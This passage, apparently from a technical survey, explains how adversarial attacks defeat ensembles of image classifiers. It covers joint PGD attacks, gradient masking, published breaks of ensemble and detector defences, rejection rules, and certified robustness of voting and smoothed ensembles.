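A transfer rate describes an attack on one model that happens to fool others. An attacker who knows the whole group can instead search directly for a perturbation that fools all of its models, or as many as the decision rule requires. The usual method is to add up the models' losses and look for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the total as large as possible:

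$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\theta_i, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the weights of model $i$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so PGD works on $k$ models as it does on one, with about $k$ times the computation per step. To obtain a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and minimizes the sum. Against a majority vote, the attacker needs to include only enough models in the sum to win the vote, and can try each such set in turn.

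A joint attack undermines a common mathematical argument for ensembles. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers majority votes among models from a Rashomon set, the many models that fit the same data almost equally well. It proves that the probability that an attack defeats the vote falls exponentially as the number of models grows, provided that the models' failures are independent or only weakly correlated. A joint attack searches for perturbations that make the models fail together, so the defender cannot assume that this condition holds.

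### What a joint perturbation costs

Fooling three models whose gradients are at right angles takes a perturbation about 1.7 times as large as fooling one. A linear example extends this result to groups of other sizes and to gradients at other angles. Suppose that near the image $x$, the lead of the correct label over the best wrong label in model $i$ is

$$m - g_i \cdot \delta$$

where $g_i$ is a direction of length 1. The margin $m$ is the same for every model, and it is also the length of the shortest perturbation that fools one of them. If the directions of $k$ models are at right angles, the shortest perturbation that fools all $k$ is

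$$\delta = m\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{k}\, m$$

If the directions are at right angles, an attacker needs a perturbation of length $1.73m$ to fool three of five models and win a majority vote, and $2.24m$ to fool all five. A perturbation of length $m$ fools any number of models if the directions are parallel. Even at right angles, the required length grows slowly with the number of models. A defender who rejects every input on which the models disagree needs four models to raise it to $2m$ and a hundred to raise it to $10m$.

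Real models usually fall somewhere between these cases. If every pair of directions has the same cosine $c$, the shortest perturbation that fools $k$ models has length

$$m\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

At $c = 0.2$, fooling three of five models takes a perturbation of size $1.46m$. A designer can also try to make the models' directions oppose one another. The lowest cosine that every pair among five models can share is $-1/4$, at which fooling three takes $2.45m$ and no perturbation fools all five. Real networks are only roughly linear, so an attacker may still find a perturbation that this linear calculation rules out.

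How the size of the attacker's change is measured also matters. Suppose five models each look at a different part of the picture, so their gradients are at right angles. If the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, the attacker can alter all five parts at once by the full amount, so fooling five models requires no larger a budget than fooling one.

Grouping should help models that are already fairly robust much more than it helps fragile ones. If one model fails at 10% of the attacker's perturbation budget, three such models at right angles fail together at 17%, so the attacker still succeeds easily. If one model fails only at 90% of the budget, fooling three takes 156%, which is more than the attacker is allowed.

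### Gradients that mislead the attacker

An attack can fail even when the models are not robust. PGD follows the gradient, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing the models' errors. This is called gradient masking, and groups of models are prone to it. A small change to a pixel usually leaves every vote unchanged, so the gradient of a vote count is zero almost everywhere. Rounding pixel values has the same effect. A defence that adds random noise gives a different gradient each time the attacker computes it.

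*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the two standard remedies. One is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which handles steps that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real step to compute the model's output, but replaces it with a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. For a step that cleans up an image, treating the step as if it returned the image unchanged often works.

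Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If $r$ stands for the random choices that the defence makes, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ draws of them:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

The attacker then uses this average in place of the ordinary gradient at each step of PGD. Both remedies require the attacker to first work out which part of the defence is causing the problem.

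### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each system and looked for the smallest perturbation that defeated it. They measured a perturbation's size as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each test, they drew 100 random images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly.

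The first system, feature squeezing, compares the label probabilities that one classifier gives for three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if the probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Its designers had reported that it told clean images from attacked ones with 99.74% accuracy in tests against static attacks. He et al. attacked it by following the gradients for the original and the smoothed copy together. They left out the copy with fewer colours because the rounding used to make it destroys the gradient, then kept only the attacked images that passed the full check on all three versions.

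The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10 the average perturbation had size 0.60, compared with 0.21 for the undefended classifier and 0.95 for one that used colour reduction alone. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 0.60 changes each value by about 1% of its range. The three versions disagreed less on the attacked images (average disagreement score 0.168) than on the originals (0.225), so a designer who treated agreement as evidence of safety would have trusted the attacked images more.

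The defence did better on MNIST, where the attack needed a perturbation of size 4.76, compared with 1.38 for the undefended classifier. A perturbation of 4.76 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 17% of its range, though He et al. describe it as very small. Most of the increase came from reducing the digits to pure black and white, which alone raised the required size to 3.86.

The second system, specialists+1, is closer to the popular idea of models that check one another. For ten classes, it has one general classifier and twenty specialists that each learn only some of the classes. When the general classifier and every specialist that covers a label agree on it, the system accepts it with full confidence. Otherwise, the system takes a vote, and low agreement suggests an attack. Its designers assumed that an attacker could not fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists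 at once.

He et al. minimised the sum of the classifiers' losses for a randomly chosen wrong label, and obtained unanimous agreement on that label for every MNIST image they attacked. The average perturbation had size 2.50, 81.2% larger than an undefended classifier required. Each label belongs to ten specialists and the classifier trained on all classes, so the attack had to fool eleven classifiers at once. The linear example would predict a perturbation 3.3 times as large as for one classifier if the classifiers' gradients were at right angles, but the attack needed one only 1.8 times as large. This suggests that the specialists shared much of their weakness despite learning different sets of classes.

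The third system combines three detectors of attacked images, each built by a different team. Gong and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original images from attacked ones. Metzen and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the inner layers of the protected network, and Feinman and colleagues estimated how typical an image's last-layer values are. The system rejects an image if any detector classifies it as attacked.

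To attack the classifier and the detectors together, He and colleagues merged them into one classifier with an extra label that means "adversarial". If $F(x)_i$ is the original classifier's score for label $i$ and $D(x)$ is the highest score from any detector, positive when that detector objects, the extra label receives the score

$$\left(D(x)+1\right)\cdot \max_i F(x)_i$$

This score is higher than every ordinary label's score exactly when at least one detector flags the input, as long as the highest ordinary score is positive. An ordinary attack that aims for a wrong label other than "adversarial" therefore has to avoid being flagged by all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, this raised the size of the image change needed from 0.11 to 0.18, or about 60%, but the change was still too small to see.

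He and colleagues also made perturbations for one detector at a time and tested them on the other two:

| Detector under test | Made for Gong | Made for Metzen | Made for Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 51% | 21% |
| Metzen | 43% | 100% | 18% |
| Feinman | 96% | 92% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added little to Gong's and Metzen's, because most perturbations that fooled either of those also fooled it. Gong's and Metzen's detectors shared fewer failures, with perturbations made for one fooling the other about half the time. A joint attack still evaded all three detectors with slightly larger perturbations, so a transfer rate of about half does not show that detectors are usefully independent.

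### Ensembles that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against attacks they had designed with the defence in mind. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, including three ensembles. Nearly all of these defences had been through such tests, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of every one.

One defense is based on error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to a message so that a receiver can recover it when some digits are wrong. Each class has a code word of zeros and ones, and each model learns to predict one digit of the code word. The system returns the class whose code word is closest to the models' combined output. Each model learns to divide the classes into two groups in a different way, which the designers hoped would stop perturbations from transferring between models.

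The designers reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (8/255 of the pixel range), which is standard for this dataset. They also reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier could label such squares correctly more than about a tenth of the time, so the attack evidently missed errors that had to exist.

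Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the way the code combined the models' outputs, where a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary steps and changed the loss, which reduced robust accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%, so the original score had come mostly from numerical instability in the attack.

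Another ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Its designers reported 13.5% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against the average of the three networks' probabilities and reduced the accuracy to 1.5% with less than a third of that budget. An attack aimed at the vote itself might have reduced it further, since it would need to fool only two of the networks.

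### Training models to have different weaknesses

The third ensemble, ADP, comes from a line of research that tries to make the models differ by design. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained all the members together and rewarded them for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong labels. For a picture of a dog, every member should rank "dog" first, but one might put "cat" second and another "ship". A perturbation that pushes the first member towards "cat" would then be less likely to push the second the same way. The reward added during training is

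$$\alpha\, H(\mathcal{F}) + \beta \log \det\left(\tilde{M}^{\top}\tilde{M}\right)$$

Each column of $\tilde{M}$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 when the columns are at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. $H(\mathcal{F})$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Rewarding it keeps some probability on the wrong labels, so that members can differ in how they distribute that probability. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each part. The basic method applies the reward to the members' predictions on unaltered images, so it affects their behaviour under attack only indirectly.

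The strongest ADP ensemble had a reported robust accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, measured with attacks of only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then used a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already mislabels and works back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the remaining images reduced accuracy to 0%. The reported accuracy was too high mainly because the first attacks stopped too early, and masking played little part.

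Keeping the weights secret does not make such defences safe either. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences, including ADP and error-correcting codes. For each defence, they trained a substitute model on labels obtained by querying it, and then attacked the substitute. Seven defences raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points compared with an undefended network.

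Other designers have tried to separate the gradients directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a penalty that grows when the members' loss gradients point in similar directions:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\right)$$

This gradient alignment loss is meant to lower $c$ in the linear example. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their ensembles only against adversarial examples made on a separately trained group of five models. For a CIFAR-10 ensemble at a budget of 0.03, the loss raised accuracy under the most successful attack from 8.6% to 50.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. At a budget of 0.09, it raised accuracy under attack only from 3.2% to 11.7%. The attacker did not know the ensemble's weights, so these results don't show how the ensemble would fare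 against a joint attack.

Two later methods build on these ideas. DVERGE trains each model on adversarial examples made for another model in the group. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes this as making each model robust to the weaknesses of the others. TRS penalises similar gradients and encourages a smooth loss, so that the gradients change less as the attack moves away from the original image.

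In 2022 Yu, Gao and Xu, in *MORA*, tested all four methods with an attack made for ensembles. They had noticed two ways in which a plain joint attack wastes effort. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when the attacker adds them, and the attack may keep working on members that it has already fooled. MORA therefore gives each member a weight that changes at every step:

$$w_i \propto \frac{\partial K}{\partial k_i}$$

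Here $k_i$ is the lead of the correct label in member $i$, and $K$ is its lead in the ensemble. The attack concentrates on members whose answers most affect the ensemble's answer, and skips any member that is already wrong. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 for ensembles that average their members' probabilities. The earlier estimates come from the designers or from Yu and colleagues' reproductions.

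| Training method | Members | Clean accuracy | Earlier estimate of robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 1.3% |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 55.6% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 7.6% |
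| TRS | 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% |

Some of this diversity is real. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept almost all of its reported robustness, and larger groups trained with DVERGE or gradient alignment did much better than small ones. But a budget of 0.01 is only about a third of the usual 8/255, and Yu and colleagues found that most of the ensembles had a robust accuracy at or near zero once the budget reached 0.02. This is roughly what we would expect of fragile models, based on the linear example. Combining them means an attacker needs a larger perturbation, but one still within an ordinary budget.

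Robustness also depended on the rule for combining answers. An attacker can defeat an average by making a few members confidently wrong, and MORA succeeded against some eight-member ensembles after fooling only two or three. A majority vote removes this weakness, but it was still the least robust rule for most of the ensembles. Eight DVERGE members reached 46% with a vote, 56% with averaged probabilities and 60% when the system added up the raw scores before converting them to probabilities. Voting is also less robust than averaging in the linear example, where an attacker facing five equal models at right angles needs a change of $2.24m$ to shift the average but only $1.73m$ to win the vote.

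More recent designers have tried to make the models differ in more than their weights. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detectors in self-driving cars, reports that different weights alone were not enough to stop attacks from transferring between models. Transforming the input as well lowered the attack success rate by a further 26.3 percentage points on average. Feature squeezing also relied on transformed inputs, and it looked strong until attackers took the transformations into account.

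### One network as its own ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's middle layers often still respond as they would to a dog. They attached a small classifier to many of the layers and combined the classifiers' predictions. The network also receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small random shifts.

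CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' predictions, is designed to stop any one layer from dominating. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest score across the layers from all of that label's scores. Each label's final score is one of the results below its highest, such as the third highest. To change the outcome, an attacker has to raise a wrong label's score in several layers.

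Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and did not use adversarial training. The perturbations that fooled the network often looked to a person like the wrong class it predicted, which seemed a good sign that the gradients carried real information.

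Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. The loss surface around an image was full of spikes, most of which vanished when they switched off the defense's randomness. They also altered a copy of the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby, but the original evaluation's attack found it only 60% of the time.

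They trained the defence with its public code and attacked 100 test images from each collection. AutoAttack left 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The 72% in the original paper came from a larger model with longer training, which the designers had not released, so the drop that Zhang and colleagues measured starts from 62%. Their own attack added one element at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
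|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more computation | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack brought the figures down to 11% and 14%. The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from targeting a plain average instead of CrossMax, and the resulting perturbations also worked against the real system. CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. This also casts doubt on another of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results, in which CrossMax gave ten separate networks 17 times the robust accuracy of standard ensembling on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 6/255.

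*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attackers had also made a mistake. The first version of their attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the perturbation budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. Perturbations could therefore reach 160/255, and the reported accuracy of nearly zero was wrong. The table gives the corrected results.

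Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper budget and found a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which is well above zero but less than half of the original claim. He argued that some of the remaining successful attacks should not count against the defence, because the altered pictures had started to look different to people too. In a lecture, most of the audience called an attacked picture of a house a road and an attacked picture of the sea a mountain when choosing from a short list, though two small, blurry pictures are weak evidence for a general point.

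### Groups of models that are already robust

These ensembles all combined models that had little robustness on their own. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead combined adversarially trained models. Its main ensemble had one model trained with standard PGD adversarial training and two trained with variants, TRADES and MART, that use different losses.

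Adding up the three models' raw scores gave the right answer on 51.9% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at about the usual budget, which was worse than the 54.9% for MART alone. On the images attacked to fool the summed scores, TRADES and MART were each still right about two thirds of the time, but confident errors from the weaker PGD-trained model often outweighed their scores. Devvrit and colleagues therefore switched to a majority vote.

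A vote has no useful gradient, so it needs attacks designed for it. In the most effective one, the attacker finds the least confident model among those that still give the right label, changes the image to fool that model, and repeats this at each step. AutoAttack left the vote with 57.3% robust accuracy when it used this method and 65.2% when it targeted the sum of the models' scores. Using only the second method would have overstated the gain in robustness by about eight points. An attack that used no gradients left 62.6%, which is some evidence that gradient masking did not inflate the result.

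The vote's advantage over MART was therefore about 2.5 percentage points. Three TRADES models that differed only in their random starting values together reached 54.9%, less than a point above a single TRADES model. The best of all 35 groups of three from a pool of seven models reached 59.8%, compared with 57.6% for its strongest member. Devvrit and colleagues chose that group by looking at the results, so its score is probably slightly too high. Groups without that strongest model gained up to 4.3 points over their best member.

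The linear example implies gains of about this size. Devvrit and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbations that PGD found for different models. It averaged 0.49 for two TRADES models and 0.20 for a TRADES model and a PGD-trained one. If the models' gradients have similar cosines, fooling both models takes a perturbation 1.16 times as large as fooling one in the first case, and 1.29 times as large in the second. This helps only on images where fooling a single model already takes nearly the whole perturbation budget, and adversarially trained models have more such images than fragile models do.

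Adding members to an ensemble does not always make it more robust, even when the members are robust. Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles at a perturbation budget of 0.03. Robust accuracy fell from 42.7% with three members to 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 83.8% to 86.7%. The comparison starts at three members, so it does not show whether three were better than one.

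## Rejecting inputs on which the models disagree

A group of models that cannot find the right answer may still avoid giving a wrong one by refusing to answer when they disagree. This is the most modest version of the third premise.

Under a unanimity rule, the system returns a label only if all $k$ models return it. Under a threshold rule, it returns a label if at least $m$ of the $k$ models do, and rejects the input otherwise. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, analyse unanimity and a threshold of just over half. To get a wrong answer past a unanimity rule, the attacker needs a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget and a wrong label $j$ for which

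$$f_1(x+\delta)=f_2(x+\delta)=\dots=f_k(x+\delta)=j\neq y$$

The system rejects an input if even one model outputs the correct label $y$ or a different wrong label. The attacker must therefore make every model output the same wrong label. Perturbations made for a single model rarely do that, but He and colleagues' joint attack on the specialists did, with a perturbation only 1.8 times the usual size.

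Adding models also makes the system reject more clean images, meaning those nobody has attacked. If each model independently mislabels 2% of clean images, a unanimity rule rejects about 10% of clean images with five models and about 18% with ten.

### Counting refusals

Suppose a group with a rejection rule gives these invented results:

| Inputs | Answered correctly | Rejected | Answered wrongly |
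|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacked | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The same 100, unaltered | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The robust accuracy is 50%, because the system still answers 50 of the 100 attacked inputs correctly. Counting every rejection as a success would raise the figure to 95%, and counting only the inputs that the system answers would give 91% (50 of 55). Under a stricter method, rejecting a clean image is a failure but rejecting an attacked one is a success. This gives 85% if the five images answered wrongly under attack are among the 90 that the system answers correctly without attack.

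On that assumption, the attack success rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. A low rate is not enough to show that a system works well, because a system that rejects everything has a rate of zero. *ATRO* (2020), a method for training classifiers that can refuse, addresses this by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller loss $c$, below one half, to a refusal. If $c$ were zero, a classifier could avoid any loss by rejecting everything.

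If $c = 0.4$, the group in the table has a loss of 23 per 100 attacked inputs and 4 per 100 clean ones. A single classifier that never rejects an input has a loss equal to its number of errors, which is 43 per 100 attacked inputs and 3 per 100 clean ones. The group has a lower overall loss only if the attacker alters more than about 5% of all inputs. Attacks are probably rarer than that in most applications, so the rejection rate on clean inputs can matter more than performance under attack.

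An attacker may also want the system to refuse inputs. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed limit sign and then needs a person to step in. If the system requires unanimity, the attacker can force a refusal by changing only one model's answer, and can pick the weakest model. Adding models therefore makes refusals easier to force, although it also makes wrong answers harder to force.

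The usual scores can fail to reveal this weakness. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, a method that trains one classifier and rejects inputs on which its confidence is low. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean images. Under attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.4 of their range, it scored 75.5% when rejections of attacked images counted as successes. Yet for 99.3% of the images, a change of at most 0.02 of that range was enough to make CCAT reject the image.

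Chen and colleagues therefore require a system to answer correctly for every perturbation up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget, and allow it to refuse only beyond that. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, CCAT succeeded on 28% of images with $\alpha = 0$, but with $\alpha = 0.05$ a change smaller than one brightness level of an ordinary image file was enough to make it fail on every image.

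### A single model that can refuse

A group that rejects inputs on which its models disagree differs from an ordinary classifier both in having several models and in being able to reject inputs. To separate the effects of these differences, the tester compares the group with a single model that rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. The tester sets the threshold so that both reject the same share of clean images, then attacks both adaptively. The attack on the single model is designed to produce a wrong label with a probability above the threshold. If the group does no better than the single model, its advantage over an ordinary classifier came from being able to reject inputs.

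Chen and colleagues provide good figures for such a baseline. They adjusted each CIFAR-10 method to reject about 5% of the clean images it would otherwise label correctly. At 8/255, an adversarially trained classifier with a confidence threshold succeeded on 50.0% of images when it was allowed to reject attacked ones.

They then replaced the threshold with a consistency check. The classifier runs ten steps of PGD on each image, within a small radius of about 1.4/255, and rejects the image if its label changes. This raised the score to 56.7%, or 57.1% with TRADES training. A single model can therefore gain about seven points by comparing two of its own predictions, using roughly ten gradient computations per image. A group of models ought to do better than that before anyone attributes its robustness to disagreement between the models.

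*Two Out of Three (ToT)* (Lee and Vijayan, 2025) also takes several predictions from one model: its label for the whole image, its label for a cropped region that a separate program picks out as the object, and a prediction based on the patterns in the network's inner layer. The first two disagreed on over 80% of attacked images when the cropped region was blurred. Without blurring, they disagreed on about 6% of clean images, but on attacked images they often agreed on the attacker's label.

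The 80% and the 6% come from different settings, and blurring also increases rejections of clean inputs, so the two figures do not describe one system. Lee and Vijayan computed the perturbations against the original classifier and saved them before testing, so the attack was static. Feature squeezing, which makes a similar comparison, also did well until researchers tested it against an adaptive attack.

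### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how much easier it is to detect an attack than to classify the altered image correctly. Let $g$ be any system that can refuse to label an image, including a group of models with a rejection rule. Call $g$ robust on an image $x$ at budget ε if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. Refusing the unaltered image counts as a failure.

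From $g$, Tramèr builds a classifier $h$ that never refuses. Given an input $z$, $h$ works as follows:

1. If $g$ gives a label for $z$, return that label.
2. If $g$ refuses, search all the points within ε/2 of $z$ for one that $g$ does label, and return its label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose $g$ is robust at ε on an image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε/2 to produce $z$. Every point in the search is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of $x$, so $g$ either labels it correctly or rejects it. The search always finds a point that $g$ labels, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $z$ and $g$ labels $x$. So $h$ returns the correct label, and is robust at ε/2 on every image on which $g$ is robust at ε.

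The proof assumes only that the measure of perturbation size is a true distance, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. It does not cover stickers and other patches when the tester measures them by the number of adjacent pixels changed.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point it labels differently. Chen and colleagues' consistency check approximates this with a smaller radius and uses PGD to search for such points.

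For a neural network, this exhaustive search is far too slow for anyone to use $h$ in practice. But $h$ needs no more training data than $g$, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. If so, an implausibly high score for $h$ is a reason to doubt the score for $g$.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. One detector's reported results came to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45. The best actual classifier reached 30% at that distance. The 12 also included feature squeezing and Feinman's detector, both of which He and colleagues had already broken. Most of the designers had tested only static attacks. The reduction doesn't prove any of the 12 results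 wrong, but for each one, either the evaluation was mistaken or the result implies an unannounced breakthrough in classification.

Certified results, which do not depend on the strength of the attacks tried, fit the factor of two closely. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr found reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Allowing a model to reject inputs therefore seems to let it withstand perturbations about twice as large with similar robust accuracy. A designer who reports a score at 8/255 for models that reject inputs on which they disagree should compare it with the robust accuracy of single classifiers at 4/255, which Tramèr put at about 79% for the best one trained without extra data.

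### Proving that no perturbation fools every model

A certificate covers every attack within the perturbation budget, so it doesn't depend on how strong the tested attack was. Jonas and Evans point out an easy certificate for a unanimity rule. If one member provably gives the correct label for every perturbation within the budget, the group can't agree on a wrong label, though it may still disagree and reject the input.

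Averaging the models' scores gives a stronger certificate. If every model scored the same wrong label above the correct one, the average would too. So if an ordinary single-model method proves that the average never favours a wrong label, the models can never all agree on the same wrong label.

Jonas and Evans tested this on MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.1. In their group of ten models, each was trained to be robust on a different digit. An attack on a 3 therefore succeeds only if the model trained to be robust on 3s misclassifies it, even if the other nine do.

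| System | Certified | Clean images answered wrongly | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.7% | 5.0% | – |
| Two models, unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Five models, unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten models, unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten models, average | 85.6% | 1.5% | – |

The average certified as many images as the unanimity rule without refusing any, so the refusals reduced clean errors but produced no measurable gain in certified robustness. Unanimity may be more robust than its certificate shows, because the proof relies on the average. The comparison doesn't include a single model with a rejection option. The single model it does include is also weak, since other single networks trained and certified by a closely related method reach about 95% on MNIST at the same budget.

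Those stronger figures appear in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which shows how a certificate for a group of models can be wrong. A cascade runs its models in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. Suppose that for one image the first model has no certificate and the second certifies "dog". For a slightly altered version, the first model may certify "cat". Each certificate is valid for its own model, but the cascade's answer has changed within the budget that its certificate was supposed to cover.

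One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.3%, but Mangal and colleagues found successful perturbations for 88.7% of the images it had certified, which left it with 11.2% accuracy under attack. Its best single member had valid certificates for 95.5% of images. On CIFAR-10 the attacks did much less damage, and the cascades' accuracy under attack stayed above the best member's certified accuracy.

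Mangal and colleagues also give a sound way to certify a vote. Only models without a certificate can change their labels within the budget, so the winning label is safe if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. In their thought experiment, each of three models has certificates for 50 of 100 images, arranged so that two models have certificates for each of the first 75. The vote then has certificates for 75 images, compared with 50 if all three models had certificates for the same images. Their first trials suggested that such an arrangement is hard to achieve on realistic data.

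### Choosing members by formal verification

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, use proofs to choose the members of a group. For each pair of networks and each of 200 clean images, a verification program searches for a perturbation that makes both networks wrong, or proves that none exists. The share of images with such a perturbation is the pair's mutual error score, $\mathrm{ME}$. In a group of $n$ networks, each network then receives a uniqueness score:

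$$\mathrm{US}(N_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ME}(N_i,N_j)$$

The designer replaces a low-scoring network with a higher-scoring spare, and repeats. On MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, these swaps raised the robust accuracy of groups of five networks on randomly chosen test images and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Swapping in low-scoring networks reduced robust accuracy, as expected. The score counts a pair as failing together even if their wrong labels differ, so it overstates the danger for a system that rejects inputs on which its models disagree.

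Verification took a lot of computation even though the networks were tiny, with 30 neurons in the hidden layer. A query about two MNIST networks typically took a few seconds, but 35% of the queries about all five together had not finished after 24 hours.

Amir and colleagues also searched for joint errors using three gradient attacks adapted from the fast gradient sign method. In 108,000 searches, verification found 49,978 joint errors and the best attack found 27,703, or 45% fewer. Stronger attacks would presumably have found some of the joint errors that the best attack missed. Even so, a gradient attack's failure to fool two models together is weak evidence that no input can fool both.

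### Certified ensembles with random noise

For larger networks, the usual route to a certificate is randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such certificates, gives the certified radius in this form:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

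Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. $p_A$ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, and $p_B$ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, no perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the answer. The limits come from sampling, so the certificate holds only with high confidence, typically 99.9%.

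Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, replaced the single network with the average of several. Noise makes each network's scores fluctuate. Averaging several networks divides the variance by the number of independent voters in Kohli's formula, with the correlation between the networks' fluctuations in place of the correlation between their errors. With less fluctuation, the correct label wins on more of the noisy copies, which raises $p_A$ and with it the radius. The table gives the average certified radius over test images:

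| Collection and training method | Networks | One network | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 10 | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency under noise | 10 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training under noise | 10 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
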